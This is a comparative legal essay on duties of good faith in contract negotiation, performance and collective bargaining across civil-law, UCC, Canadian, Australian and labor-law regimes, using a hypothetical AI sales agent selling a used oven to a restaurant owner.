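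The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for international commercial contracts, drawn up by an intergovernmental institute in Rome. They apply mainly when the parties or an arbitrator choose them. Under Article 2.1.15, a party is free to negotiate and isn't liable merely because the talks fail, but it must pay for losses it causes by negotiating or breaking off talks in bad faith. In 2008, judges of China's Supreme People's Court referred to this article when commenting on a dispute between a television manufacturer and a parts supplier (UNILEX, *Shaanxi Xianyang Nebula Machinery Ltd. v. Rainbow Electronics Group Inc*, 2008).

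### What a party must reveal

The clearest disclosure rule is Article 1112-1 of the French Civil Code. A party that knows a piece of information is decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other party is legitimately unaware of it or relies on the first party to provide it. The information must also bear directly on the contract's content or the parties' status. The party claiming it was owed the information must prove that it was, and the other party must prove that it provided it.

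The duty does not cover an estimate of what the goods are worth. Article 1137, which treats deliberate concealment of decisive information as fraud, has the same exception. This partly answers the worry in *Martel* about bottom lines. A French dealer must disclose decisive information about the oven but need not disclose its estimate of the oven's value or, almost certainly, the $6,800.

The other systems are less precise. German courts require a party to volunteer information only where the other side could expect it in good faith, especially if the fact could defeat the purpose of the contract. Under Article 1338 of the Italian code, a party that knows, or should know, of a reason why the contract would be invalid must warn the other. This duty is narrow and close to Jhering's original idea, but Italian courts derive broader duties to inform from Article 1337. According to Han, Article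 1338 inspired the Chinese rule on concealment, though the Chinese rule covers all "important facts". The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1957 that a buyer must look into the facts, and in 1966 that a seller must disclose the material ones.

These rules matter for **the silent fault (move 3)**. Under section 551, the dealer's agent could probably have kept quiet about the burner unless asked, but a French court might well require it to speak. The fault is a fact about the oven rather than an opinion about its value, the agent knew of it, and it would have cost $1,100 to repair. The dealer's best defense would be that the owner's ignorance was not "legitimate", because any restaurant owner can turn on a burner before buying. If the silence was deliberate and the owner would otherwise have insisted on substantially different terms, the owner could also have the contract annulled for fraud. German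 and Chinese law would also tend to favor the owner if the agent deliberately hid an important defect.

An owner who paid $8,500 for an oven worth $8,400 and keeps it would recover only $100 from a remedy that restores the owner's position before the contract. To recover the full $1,100, the owner would have to rely on the law of sale, which gives buyers separate remedies for defective goods.

Negotiators also have duties about information they receive. The French code makes a party liable for using or disclosing confidential information from the talks without permission. Chinese law protects business secrets, a narrower category. Han describes a man who found errors in Microsoft's software for typing Chinese and faxed the company some of his findings, hoping to be paid. They reached no agreement, and Microsoft later corrected the errors. The trial court rejected his claim because the findings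 did not meet the statutory definition of a business secret, and the parties settled on appeal.

### Talks without any intention to agree

**The stalled talks (move 4)** are a clear case of bad faith under the UNIDROIT Principles. Article 2.1.15 expressly covers a party that enters or continues negotiations while intending not to reach an agreement. *Agreements to negotiate in good faith* (Cohen, 2016, draft) includes an example from the commentary, in which a company negotiates at length for a restaurant it doesn't want, only to keep the owner from selling to a competitor. The competitor buys another restaurant, and the owner eventually sells for less. The company must pay the owner the difference in price.

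The same reasoning applies to a buyer. If the competitor's sale had a similar oven for $7,600 and the restaurant owner later has to pay $8,300, the loss is $700. The Chinese code addresses sham negotiation directly, and a German, Italian or Dutch court could address it through the general duty of good faith. French law clearly treats it as a wrong, but it is less clear whether the owner could recover the $700. Article 1112 excludes the gains expected from the failed contract, and its text doesn't mention a bargain the victim could have had with someone else.

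Proof is still a problem. German law reverses the burden of proof only for fault, so the owner must first prove a breach, which here means showing that the dealer never meant to sell. As in a common-law court, the best evidence would be the dealer's instructions to its agent.

### Can the parties contract out?

In France, parties cannot contract out of their duties to negotiate in good faith and to inform each other. Article 1104 of the Civil Code makes good faith in negotiation a matter of public policy, and Article 1112-1 forbids parties to limit or exclude the duty to inform.

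German law gives parties more room to exclude liability. Section 276(3) prevents them from excluding liability for intentional wrongs in advance, but a negotiated clause can exclude liability for negligence. The limits on standard terms are tighter. Article 1229 of the Italian code voids clauses that exclude liability in advance for intentional wrongs or gross negligence. A Dutch court can refuse to apply a clause if relying on it would be unacceptable by the standards of reasonableness and fairness. The UNIDROIT Principles don't let parties exclude the general duty of good faith, though commercial parties can usually avoid the Principles by not choosing them.

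An early warning that nothing is final can make reliance unreasonable, as it can under the common law. But Harris Sliwoski's *China LOI and MOU*, written under the old Contract Law, warns foreign companies that they can be liable in China for how they negotiate even if they call a preliminary document "non-binding".

### What the owner recovers for the gas line

In **the gas line (move 5)**, suppose the parties were about to agree on $8,000, which makes the reliance loss $2,400 and the expectation loss $1,500. Suppose the agent also wrote, "The oven is yours, go ahead with the gas line," and the dealer then withdrew for no good reason. A German court would probably not hold the dealer liable if the agent had only suggested getting the kitchen ready.

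| Law | Likely award | The lost gain of $1,500 | Is reliance loss capped at expectation loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $2,400 | Not recoverable | Generally no |
| France | $2,400, if the line counts as a cost of the talks | Excluded by Article 1112 | No cap in the code |
| Italy | $2,400 | Generally not recoverable | No cap in Articles 1337 and 1338 |
| Netherlands | Part or all of $2,400; up to $3,900 in the final stage | Recoverable in the final stage | No fixed cap |
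| China | $2,400 | Generally not recoverable | Scholars disagree |
| UNIDROIT | $2,400 | Generally not recoverable | No cap in Article 2.1.15 |

The French entry is uncertain because the court in *Manoukian* allowed only the costs of the negotiation and of preliminary studies. It refused compensation for lost profits, and even for the lost chance of profits, reasoning that the wrongful withdrawal had not caused that loss. The Cour de cassation repeated this in 2006 in a case about a failed property development, and the code now has the same rule. A gas line is neither a negotiating cost nor a study, but Kottenhagen quotes a French appeal court that in 1992 held a withdrawal wrongful where one party had encouraged the other to incur expenses in readiness for the contract, which fits the owner's position well.

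In the Netherlands, the owner might recover some costs even if the dealer was entitled to leave. An appeal court in Arnhem held in 2009 that a party who leaves negotiations may have to share the other side's preparation and investment costs as well as its negotiating costs. The court added that judges should be readier to award these costs if the party who left knew of the spending, agreed to it or asked for it. Ruygvoorn (2011) reports the decision in *Bestaat de 'tweede fase' uit Plas/Valburg nog?* but would himself allow at most part of the negotiating costs.

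A cap is meant to keep a party from ending up better off because a deal failed than it would have been if the deal had gone through. Section 307 of the German code, since repealed, set such a cap for contracts that were impossible to perform. Han reports that some Chinese scholars, inspired by that section, want a similar cap for culpa in contrahendo generally, while others reject it.

A cap should not reduce the owner's $2,400 to $1,500. The $1,500 is what the owner would have gained after paying for the gas line. The owner is now $2,400 out of pocket, so moving from that loss to a $1,500 gain would take $3,900, which is the amount the cap should use. Using $1,500 instead would deduct the cost of the line twice.

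The cap matters only if the owner would have lost money on the purchase. Suppose that $9,500 is the oven's value *before* subtracting the cost of the line. At a price of $8,000, the owner would then have lost $900 even if the sale had gone ahead. The oven would have been worth $1,500 more than its price, so a cap would limit the award to $1,500 and leave the owner to bear the $900 loss. Han draws on the American scholars Fuller and Perdue, who would cap recovery of what a party spends on performing the contract itself, but not of other spending that relies on it. The gas line probably falls into the second category, because the contract required the owner only to pay for the oven.

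### Which country's law applies

These differences matter most when the dealer and the owner are in different countries. In *Tacconi* (2002), an Italian company sued a German one for breaking off negotiations in bad faith, and the European Court of Justice had to decide whether this was a claim in contract or tort. The court reasoned that a contractual obligation is one a party has freely accepted. The law had imposed this duty on the German company, so the court treated the claim as tort, and the Italian company could sue where the harm occurred.

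The EU's Rome II Regulation also classes culpa in contrahendo as non-contractual, but Article 12 applies the law that governs the contract, or that would have governed it if the parties had concluded one. Hage-Chahine, in *Culpa in Contrahendo in European Private International Law*, describes finding the applicable law as potentially "a complex and tedious task", but it is often simple for an ordinary sale of goods, where the law of the seller's country usually applies unless the parties choose otherwise. A French restaurant negotiating to buy from a dealer in England would therefore usually be subject to English law, including *Walford v Miles*, while an English restaurant negotiating to buy from a French dealer would usually be subject to the French duties.

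### Are the duties too vague?

Lord Ackner's complaint that a seller would not know when it may withdraw also has supporters in civil-law countries. A French appeal court warned in 1969 that imposing liability too easily for abandoned talks would seriously harm individual freedom and business security. Kottenhagen describes a related worry from classical contract theory, that people will think twice before they start negotiating if they risk liability. Han considers the Chinese disclosure rule vague, with "little or no operational power". Li, writing while China was preparing its Civil Code, still treated the existence of a duty to negotiate in good faith as disputed.

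Courts have mainly responded by making liability hard to establish. The French court of 1969 required the fault to be obvious and indisputable. German judges require that a contract appeared certain. *Kroniek van het vermogensrecht 2005* (Hartlief and Tjittes, 2005), a review of the year's case law, highlights the Dutch Supreme Court's description of its own test as strict and calling for restraint. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, is similarly strict about when parties are at fault for proposing impossible terms to wreck the talks. The terms must be obviously and objectively unreasonable, and it must be easy to prove what the party stood to gain by breaking off.

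High thresholds reduce the chilling effect, since a party that makes no promises and gives honest reasons faces little risk of liability. They have done less to make the law predictable. The Dutch Supreme Court mentioned the middle stage of *Plas v Valburg* only once, in 1982. After the 2005 decision, some scholars concluded that the stage no longer existed. Others wanted to keep it because without it the law would jump from no compensation to full lost profits. Ruygvoorn found appeal courts still recognizing it in 2011. The tests also deal mostly with withdrawal, so they offer little help to a seller deciding which defects to mention.

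### Early work on AI negotiators

Scholars have only begun to apply these duties to AI-driven negotiation. *Legal Challenges Related to Contractual Negotiations via AI Technologies* compares Egypt and the United Arab Emirates with the European Union. Neither Arab country has specific rules for such negotiations, so a victim must prove damage, an error by the AI system and a causal link under general civil law. The developer or the user may be liable, depending on the source of the error. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The study recommends clearer statutory definitions, specialized regulators and insurance.

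For an error, the study requires a deficiency in the system's programming or performance. That would cover an agent that misquotes a price, but an agent that stalls the restaurant owner on the dealer's orders may be working perfectly. Culpa in contrahendo suits that case better because it depends on how one party treated the other, whether or not anything malfunctioned. Existing civil law also eases part of the problem of proof, because a German dealer must disprove its own fault and a French dealer that owed the owner information must prove that it gave that information. The French dealer should find this easy if its agent mentioned the burner and keeps complete transcripts.

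## What does good faith require once a contract exists?

Suppose the dealer's agent and the restaurant owner agree on $8,000 for the oven, with delivery on Thursday. In the United States, each now owes the other a duty of good faith that neither owed before they agreed. The duty comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that two private bodies draft and the states enact, sometimes with changes. Article 2 of the UCC covers sales of goods, including used ovens.

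### The two-part definition

The Nebraska Legislature's version of section 1-304, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-304*, imposes "an obligation of good faith" in the performance and enforcement of every contract under the code. Performance means doing what the contract requires, such as delivering the oven. Enforcement means insisting on one's rights under it, such as demanding payment.

Section 1-201(b)(20) defines good faith as honesty in fact plus the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Honesty in fact is subjective because it depends on what the party knew and meant, while fair dealing is objective. CALI's *Good Faith*, a lesson for law students, illustrates the difference with a bank that refused to extend a customer's credit. The customer would struggle to prove dishonesty without documents, but could call another banker to testify that a reasonable bank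 would have lent the money.

At first, the general definition of good faith required only honesty, and only merchants trading in goods also had to meet the objective standard. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1* recounts how the drafters extended that standard to almost everyone as they revised the code one article at a time. Letters of credit are the main exception. Some states kept the older general definition, but the dealer is a merchant and has to meet both the honesty requirement and the objective standard under either definition.

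The same comment distinguishes fair dealing from care. A dealer that carelessly sends the oven to the wrong address may well have broken the contract, but it has not acted in bad faith.

The owner also cannot sue for bad faith alone. An official comment quoted in *Okla. Stat. tit. 12A § 1-304* rules out an independent claim, so the owner has to connect the bad faith to a particular duty or power under the contract. Oklahoma's highest court suggested in 1996 that bad faith could be a separate tort, but the commentary on the state's revised code calls that view contrary to basic contract law.

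### Why initial negotiation falls outside

Section 1-304 mentions performance and enforcement but not formation. The official comment on its predecessor, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, lists particular applications of the duty of good faith, all of which presuppose a contract. They include a seller's right to replace a defective delivery and a merchant buyer's duty to look after goods it has rejected.

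Section 205 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* extends the duty of good faith to contracts of all kinds, including those for land and services. Comment c expressly excludes good faith in the formation of a contract. The drafters thought other law dealt with bad faith in bargaining, such as the rules on fraud and duress, and they cited labor law as an example of a statutory duty to bargain in good faith.

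The Restatement's description of good faith also fits a contract better than a negotiation. In the passage that the contract scholar Feinman quotes, good faith means faithfulness to "an agreed common purpose" and consistency with the other party's justified expectations. Two strangers haggling over an oven have no agreed purpose yet, but they can have justified expectations. German and Dutch courts protect some of those expectations before any contract exists, which American drafters chose not to do.

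Under section 1-302, the parties cannot disclaim the duty, but they can agree on standards for measuring it if those standards are not manifestly unreasonable. For example, the dealer and the owner could agree that the dealer may request a delivery surcharge only if it produces the carrier's invoice.

It therefore matters when the contract was made, which can be hard to determine. Under Section 2-204, a contract for sale can exist even if nobody can say exactly when the parties made it. If the owner writes "OK, $8,000 works" and the agent replies "Great, I'll send the paperwork", the duty of good faith may already apply.

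### The extra $500

On Wednesday the agent learns that the restaurant must reopen on Friday. It writes that the dealer will release the oven only for another $500. The owner has no time to find a different oven and agrees to pay $8,500.

Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner's new promise would not be binding, because the dealer gave nothing for it beyond the oven it already owed. Section 2-209 removes the requirement to give something new in return when modifying a contract for the sale of goods, which makes it easier for businesses to adjust their contracts. The duty of good faith replaces that requirement as the protection against extortion. Under comment 2, reproduced in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a modification extorted "without legitimate commercial reason" is ineffective. The dealer could not make the promise binding by adding a baking tray, because a token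 extra does not cure bad faith.

The agent's openness about its motive would not help either. Comment e to section 205 gives a nearly identical example of candid but unfair dealing, in which one party exploits the other's pressing need to extort a change to a contract for the sale of goods.

The price therefore remains $8,000, and an owner who has paid $8,500 should be able to reclaim the difference. Writing "under protest" when paying would be wise, because section 1-308 then preserves the owner's rights. If the owner refuses to pay, the dealer withholds the oven, and a comparable one costs $9,000, the owner can recover the extra $1,000. Revenue lost by staying closed on Friday is harder to recover, because a seller is liable only for needs it had reason to know about when it made the contract. The owner may therefore give in to the demand even though the law condemns it.

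Suppose instead that the carrier's charge has risen by $1,500. The dealer would accept $6,800, so it stood to gain $1,200 at the agreed price and now expects to lose $300. Under Comment 2, a market shift that turns a sale into a loss may justify asking for a change, even if the shift is too mild to excuse the dealer from delivering. The agent may ask for the $500, and the owner may refuse and still insist on delivery.

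An agent with a good reason to change a contract's terms may still breach good faith if it makes threats. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeals court considered whether a steel producer had reasonable grounds to seek higher prices and whether those grounds were its honest motive. The producer's rising costs satisfied the first test, but it failed the second, partly because it had threatened to stop supplying the buyer altogether.

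### Prices left open and long relationships

The duty also limits bargaining power when a contract leaves something for one party to decide. Under section 2-305, the dealer and the owner can make a binding contract that lets the dealer set the price later, but the dealer must set it in good faith. If the agent charged $9,500 because it had heard about Friday, while listing similar ovens at $8,000, the owner could object. **The unexplained offer (move 6)** doesn't raise this problem before a contract exists, because an owner who dislikes $9,200 can leave.

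Courts don't usually examine these prices closely. Under the official comments, a seller's posted price is normally sufficient. In *Shell Oil v. HRN* (2004), gas station operators argued that Shell had set its wholesale price to drive some of them out of business. The Supreme Court of Texas held that a commercially reasonable price, applied without discrimination, met the good faith requirement whatever the alleged motive.

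Firms that deal with each other for years do much of their bargaining under an existing contract. Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, describes a dispute between BouMatic, which makes dairy equipment, and its longtime dealer in a rich Canadian farming county. BouMatic wanted him out and allegedly threatened to stop supplying him or to shrink or eliminate his territory. He sold his dealership to a neighboring one for just over half of what he thought it was worth, then sued. A jury awarded him damages for breach of the duty of good faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2015. BouMatic had used its position under the existing contract to force the sale, even though the sale was a new bargain with a different company.

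### What does "good faith" mean?

American scholars have disagreed about whether good faith has any content of its own. Robert Summers argued in 1968 that it doesn't. He called it an "excluder", a term that rules out many different kinds of bad faith. On his view, a judge should ask which bad conduct it rules out in the case at hand. Feinman reports that the Restatement adopted this analysis, and its comments offer examples rather than a formula. The comments did not adopt the full scope of Summers's analysis, which also covered bad faith in negotiation, including bargaining with no serious intention to contract and hiding known defects in goods.

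Steven Burton thought a list gave judges too little guidance. In 1980 he proposed a test for cases where a contract leaves one party some discretion. Each party gives up certain opportunities by contracting, and a party acts in bad faith if it uses its discretion to take them back. Suppose a baker agrees to buy all the gas it needs at a fixed price. If the market price then doubles, the baker may not inflate its "needs" and resell the surplus, because it gave up speculation in gas when it signed. Summers replied that the test doesn't remove the difficulty, since the judge still has to work out which opportunities the party gave up.

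Judge Richard Posner cited both scholars in *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1991), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. In 1968 the retailer J.C. Penney sold properties to General Electric's pension trust and leased them back for 25 years. Paragraph 34 of the lease let the tenant ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least $250,000, and required both sides to negotiate the financing in good faith. If the talks failed, the tenant could buy the property back for roughly its original price plus 6 percent a year.

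Market Street Associates later took over the lease of a Milwaukee shopping center, where a drugstore chain wanted a new store. Market Street first tried to borrow elsewhere, then to buy the center, for which the trust wanted $3 million. In 1988 it asked the trust for $2 million in financing, without mentioning paragraph 34. The trust refused because it wasn't interested in loans below $7 million. Market Street then announced that it was buying the center under paragraph 34, apparently for only $1 million.

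Posner, citing *Laidlaw v. Organ*, the tobacco case, accepted that a buyer may profit from knowing the market better than the seller, because without that reward people would not invest in finding things out. But he considered it "sharp dealing" to deliberately take advantage of a contract partner's oversight about its own rights. He wrote that this, like theft, produces nothing of value and makes everyone spend money on protection. He placed good faith halfway between a trustee's loyalty and the bare duty not to commit fraud, and saw it as an estimate of what the parties would have written if they had foreseen the problem.

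He also explained why the contract makes a difference. Before signing, the parties are wary and neither expects the other to be forthcoming, so silence deceives nobody. After signing, they depend on each other and lower their guard.

The second argument is a better reason than the first for starting the duty at signature. The first argument's comparison with theft would justify some duty during negotiation too, because people also spend money then to protect themselves from tricks. The second depends on how wary people are while negotiating, and a restaurant owner chatting with a friendly, fluent agent might not be on guard at all.

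The court sent the case back for trial because the outcome depended on whether Market Street's general partner had believed the trust knew about paragraph 34. The trial judge found that the partner had tried to trick the trust, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that result in 1994.

The $500 demand based on the Friday deadline is in bad faith under all three approaches. Extorting a modification is a recognized kind of bad faith, so it belongs on Summers's list. For Burton, the dealer gave up the chance to exploit the owner's urgency when it agreed to $8,000. Posner would ask whether buyers would knowingly accept a contract that let the seller raise the price just before delivery, and few would.

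The rise in the carrier's charge is a less clear case. A fixed price normally leaves that risk with the seller, so on Burton's reasoning the dealer gave up the chance to pass the increase on. Comment 2 still allows the dealer to ask the owner to pay more. Burton's reasoning and Comment 2 are compatible if the owner is free to refuse, but they conflict once the agent refuses to deliver unless the owner agrees.

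### Canada's duty of honest performance

Canadian judges had left open whether a duty to bargain in good faith exists, but in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014) they recognized a duty that applies to the performance of a contract. Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company, Can-Am, under a contract that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. Can-Am planned to make him merge with a competitor who wanted his business. When Bhasin asked about the plan, a company official equivocated, although Can-Am regarded the merger as settled. Can-Am then declined to renew his contract.

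According to McMillan's *Let's Be Honest* (2014), a law firm's bulletin, a unanimous court recognized good faith as an "organizing principle" of contract law and held that every party must perform honestly. People can sue directly for a breach of this duty of honest performance, but not for a breach of the broader principle. The duty forbids parties to lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performance. It does not require loyalty, disclosure, or giving up advantages under the contract. Can-Am was free not to renew but had to compensate Bhasin for the value his business lost because of the dishonesty.

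The Supreme Court of Canada's *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020) brought the duty closer to negotiation. Christopher Callow's company cleared snow for a group of condominium corporations under a two-winter contract that they could end on ten days' notice. After the first winter they decided to end it but did not tell him. Over the spring and summer, he discussed a renewal with two board members and came away thinking he would probably get another two years. He did extra work for free to improve his chances. One board member wrote in an email that he hadn't said a word to Callow, who was "under the impression we're keeping him for winter again". The corporations gave notice in September, after Callow had passed up the chance to bid for other winter work.

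The Court of Appeal for Ontario ruled against Callow on the ground that any deception was about a future contract. The boundary in American law is almost exactly the same. The Supreme Court reversed. A contractor who is led to think that a renewal is likely will naturally infer that his current contract is safe, so the hints also misled Callow about the corporations' existing right to terminate. The corporations did not have to announce their decision early, but they had to correct the false impression they had created.

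The misleading statements came up in renewal talks, and the damage was a lost chance to find business elsewhere, much like the harm in **the stalled talks (move 4)**, where the owner misses a competitor's sale. But unlike the oven buyer, Callow had an existing contract, and the deception concerned it. If his last winter had already ended, the same hints would have fallen outside the duty. The majority insisted on this limit, explaining that dishonesty while the parties happen to have a contract isn't enough.

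Five judges awarded damages for expectation loss, while three others agreed with the result but would have compensated only reliance loss. The amounts were the same on these facts, and all eight restored an award that included about $64,000 in lost profit and $15,000 for leased equipment. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented because she thought the majority had blurred the line between permissible silence and misleading silence. Her concern is reasonable, since the main evidence was a series of casual conversations, but the email makes this an unusually clear case of knowing deception.

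The third decision, *Wastech* (2021), concerned discretion. According to a summary by DWW, Wastech hauled waste to three disposal sites at different rates, and the Vancouver region's sewerage and drainage district had absolute discretion over how much went to each. In 2011 the district changed the allocation, which reduced Wastech's profit. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021) explains that a party breaches the duty of good faith if it exercises a contractual discretion unreasonably, meaning in a way unconnected to the purposes for which the contract granted it. Wastech lost because the district had used its discretion for its intended purpose, to run the disposal system efficiently. As with honest performance, the parties cannot exclude this duty.

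### What an AI negotiator could take from the definition

The two parts of the UCC's definition of good faith pose different problems for a machine. Honesty in fact depends on a state of mind, and Eisenberg (2018) argues in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* that a sincere belief must also be rational and have some basis in morality. A court could look for evidence of honesty in the principal's instructions and the agent's logs. The logs can show whether the agent had the contract in its context and which facts it had retrieved, but they are weaker evidence of why it made a demand.

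The fair dealing half can be applied to conduct alone. An expert could testify about whether a reasonable equipment dealer would have asked for $500 on Wednesday, regardless of what was happening inside the agent. A developer could also turn several of the rulings into instructions not to reopen an agreed price without a reason the other side can check, not to threaten to withhold delivery, and to correct any false impression the agent created.

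The phrase "commercial standards" is the weak point, because AI negotiators are too new to have settled ones. If sellers' agents all began to demand surcharges just before delivery, the dealer would argue that this was now normal in the trade. A court could reply that the standards must be *reasonable*, but only years later, and the developer has to choose the agent's behavior now. Section 1-302 partly solves this by letting the parties write their own standards into the contract.

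If the definition applied before a contract, its honesty half would forbid **the false limit (move 2)** as well as **the invented rival (move 1)**. Custom would be no excuse, because the definition requires honesty as well as compliance with commercial standards. But the fair dealing half would be much harder to apply without an existing agreement. On Wednesday, the owner can object to paying $8,500 because the dealer had promised the oven for $8,000. In **the Friday deadline (move 7)**, the agent raises its price before anyone has agreed to anything, so the owner has no such promise to point to.

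## What does labor law require of the parties at the bargaining table?

American labor law requires an employer and a union to negotiate in good faith before they have agreed on anything. American sales law imposes no such duty on a buyer and a seller. The labor duty is mostly about process. Both sides have to meet, discuss each other's proposals and try to reach a contract, but neither has to make concessions.

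### Who owes the duty, and when

The duty comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private employers in the United States. The act also created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that holds union elections and rules on charges of unfair labor practices. Section 8(a)(5) forbids employers from refusing to bargain with the union that represents their employees. In 1947 Congress added section 8(b)(3), which places the same duty on unions.

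The duty starts once a majority of the employees in a unit, such as the nurses at one hospital, have chosen a union and the union asks to bargain. Usually the Board has held an election and certified the result. The employer must then bargain with the union as the representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. An employer may refuse to discuss a raise with an employee who has no union.

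Section 8(d) requires the parties to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about wages, hours and other terms of employment. If they agree, they must sign a written contract when either side asks for one. But the obligation "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal" or to make a concession. The parties may also discuss other subjects, as long as neither insists on one of them to the point of impasse, where further talks would be useless. The NLRB's *Collective bargaining (Section 8(d) & 8(b)(3))* lists such insistence as an example of how a union can break the law.

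Congress added the limit on concessions, in section 8(d), because by 1947 some members feared that the Board was deciding which concessions employers had to make. In 1935 the chairman of the Senate committee had promised that the original act would only escort the union to the employer's door, and that "what happens behind those doors is not inquired into". The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Insurance Agents' International Union, AFL-CIO* (1960) recounts how the Board nevertheless came to examine the talks themselves. The Court admitted that the two halves of section 8(d) are in tension, since it is hard to enforce a serious attempt to agree without pushing somebody to give ground.

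### How the Board detects surface bargaining

Surface bargaining means appearing to negotiate without intending to reach agreement. An employer that wants to get rid of a union can meet it every week, listen politely and reject every proposal. No single rejection breaks the law, so the Board has to infer the employer's purpose from its conduct as a whole.

In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956), Justice Felix Frankfurter described how to judge whether a party is bargaining in good faith. The evidence includes the parties' earlier relations, the events that led up to the talks and how the talks went. A party that has resolved in advance never to budge is not bargaining in good faith, but a stubborn party may be, even if an outsider would find its position unreasonable.

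In *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), the Board listed several signs of bad faith: unreasonable demands, delaying tactics, attempts to bypass the union, sending a negotiator without enough authority, withdrawing terms already agreed, and scheduling meetings arbitrarily. The Board looks for a pattern, so an employer that does one of these things once has probably not broken the law.

The Board can also test a party's reasons against what the party does elsewhere. In *H.K. Porter*, a union at a Virginia plant wanted the company to deduct union dues from members' wages, an arrangement called a check-off. The company refused, though its representative admitted that the deductions would cause no inconvenience. The company already made similar deductions for charities, and it deducted union dues at some of its other plants. The Board concluded that the company was refusing only to frustrate agreement.

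A federal appeals court thought the Board could order the company to grant the check-off, and the Board did so. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Board can require the parties to negotiate but cannot make either accept a term. The Board could therefore only order more bargaining, more than eight years after the employees had chosen their union.

General Electric's conduct was harder to judge because the company did make a serious offer. After a 1946 strike, it adopted an approach called Boulwarism, named for Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who devised it. The company researched what its employees wanted and worked out what it considered a fair package. It then announced that it would change the offer only if the union produced new facts, and promoted the offer heavily to employees. In the 1960 talks, it also withheld information the union had requested and tried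 to deal separately with local branches.

In 1969 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's finding of bad faith. The majority objected to combining take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about the company's firmness that the company could no longer change its position. It did not forbid firm first offers. Judge Henry Friendly, who dissented in part, thought the majority's position was hard to reconcile with section 8(d). The line between lawful firmness and bad faith is blurry, and the ruling came nine years after the talks.

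### Proof, pressure and unilateral changes

A negotiator who claims to be unable to afford a demand may have to prove it. In *Truitt*, a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that it was undercapitalized, had never paid dividends and would go out of business if it raised wages by more than 2½ cents. The union asked to have an accountant examine the company's books, and then asked for any records that would support the claim. The company refused, saying that the information was not pertinent and that the union had no legal right to it.

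The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Board's finding of bad faith. Justice Hugo Black wrote that claims in bargaining "should be honest claims", and that an argument worth making is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The company did not have to open all its records, because the Board had asked only for "reasonable proof". Black added that an employer who pleaded inability to pay would not always owe evidence. Justice Frankfurter and two colleagues objected that the Board had treated one refusal as decisive and ignored the rest of the talks.

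The Board has since distinguished claims of inability to pay from claims of unwillingness to pay. In *Nielsen Lithographing* (1991), it held that a company need not show its finances if it says only that it needs lower costs to stay competitive, because that is not a claim that it cannot pay. A well-advised employer can therefore avoid disclosure under *Truitt* by citing competitiveness instead of inability to pay.

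In *Katz* (1962), a steel fabricator changed its sick leave and granted raises without consulting the union while the two were still negotiating those terms. One wage increase was more generous than the company had offered at the table. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board could find a violation without showing that the company had bargained in bad faith overall, because such changes make the talks pointless whatever the employer's motive.

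Under the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer must wait until the parties reach agreement or an overall impasse before changing employment terms. Exceptions apply if the union prevents both, if an economic emergency compels prompt action, or if the change concerns a recurring event such as an annual merit review and the union has had a chance to bargain over it. This part of the duty is comparatively easy to enforce because the Board can compare the terms before and after the change.

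Economic pressure, by contrast, is lawful. In *Insurance Agents*, the insurer Prudential and a union of its sales agents bargained for six months in 1956. The Board did not dispute that the union wanted a contract. But once the old contract had expired, the agents also harassed the company by refusing to sell new policies for a time, reporting late, holding "sit-in mornings" at the office and asking policyholders to sign petitions. The Board considered these tactics the opposite of reasoned discussion.

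The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the union. Justice William Brennan called economic pressure "part and parcel" of collective bargaining. He reasoned that if the Board could choose which forms of pressure each side might use, it would influence the terms they agreed on, and that Congress had not given it the job of evening out bargaining power.

Brennan quoted the labor scholar Archibald Cox, who had asked whether it is an abuse to threaten a department store with a strike two weeks before Easter, when a strike would hurt the store most. Brennan thought this was not a question for the Board to decide. The American duty to bargain would probably not stop the dealer's agent from doing much the same thing in **the Friday deadline (move 7)**, where the agent raises the price because the restaurant must reopen.

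### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

The Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated industries, requires the parties to bargain in good faith and to make every reasonable effort to reach an agreement. In *Royal Oak Mines* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada treated good faith as a subjective test and reasonable effort as an objective one. A party can therefore break the law even if it sincerely believes in its position.

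The case arose from an 18-month dispute at a gold mine in Yellowknife, during which a striker's bomb killed nine men underground. The company had dismissed some of the strikers and would not agree to a normal process for reviewing the dismissals. The labor board ordered it to offer again the terms of a tentative agreement from before the strike, leaving a few points for further talks. The judges upheld the order by four to three, and the majority thought no union could accept the company's refusal to allow a normal review. An American board could not have issued such an order after *H.K. Porter*.

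Section 228 of Australia's Fair Work Act 2009 requires the parties to attend meetings at reasonable times and recognize each other's representatives. They must disclose relevant information promptly, unless it is confidential or commercially sensitive. They must also respond promptly to proposals, consider them genuinely and give reasons for their responses, and they must avoid capricious or unfair conduct that undermines bargaining. As in the United States, no party has to make a concession. The Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal, can order a party to comply, and since 2023 it has also been able to settle the outstanding terms itself if it finds the talks intractable.

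A tribunal can check most of this list without deciding what anyone intended. The exception is "genuine" consideration, which raises the problem of surface bargaining again.

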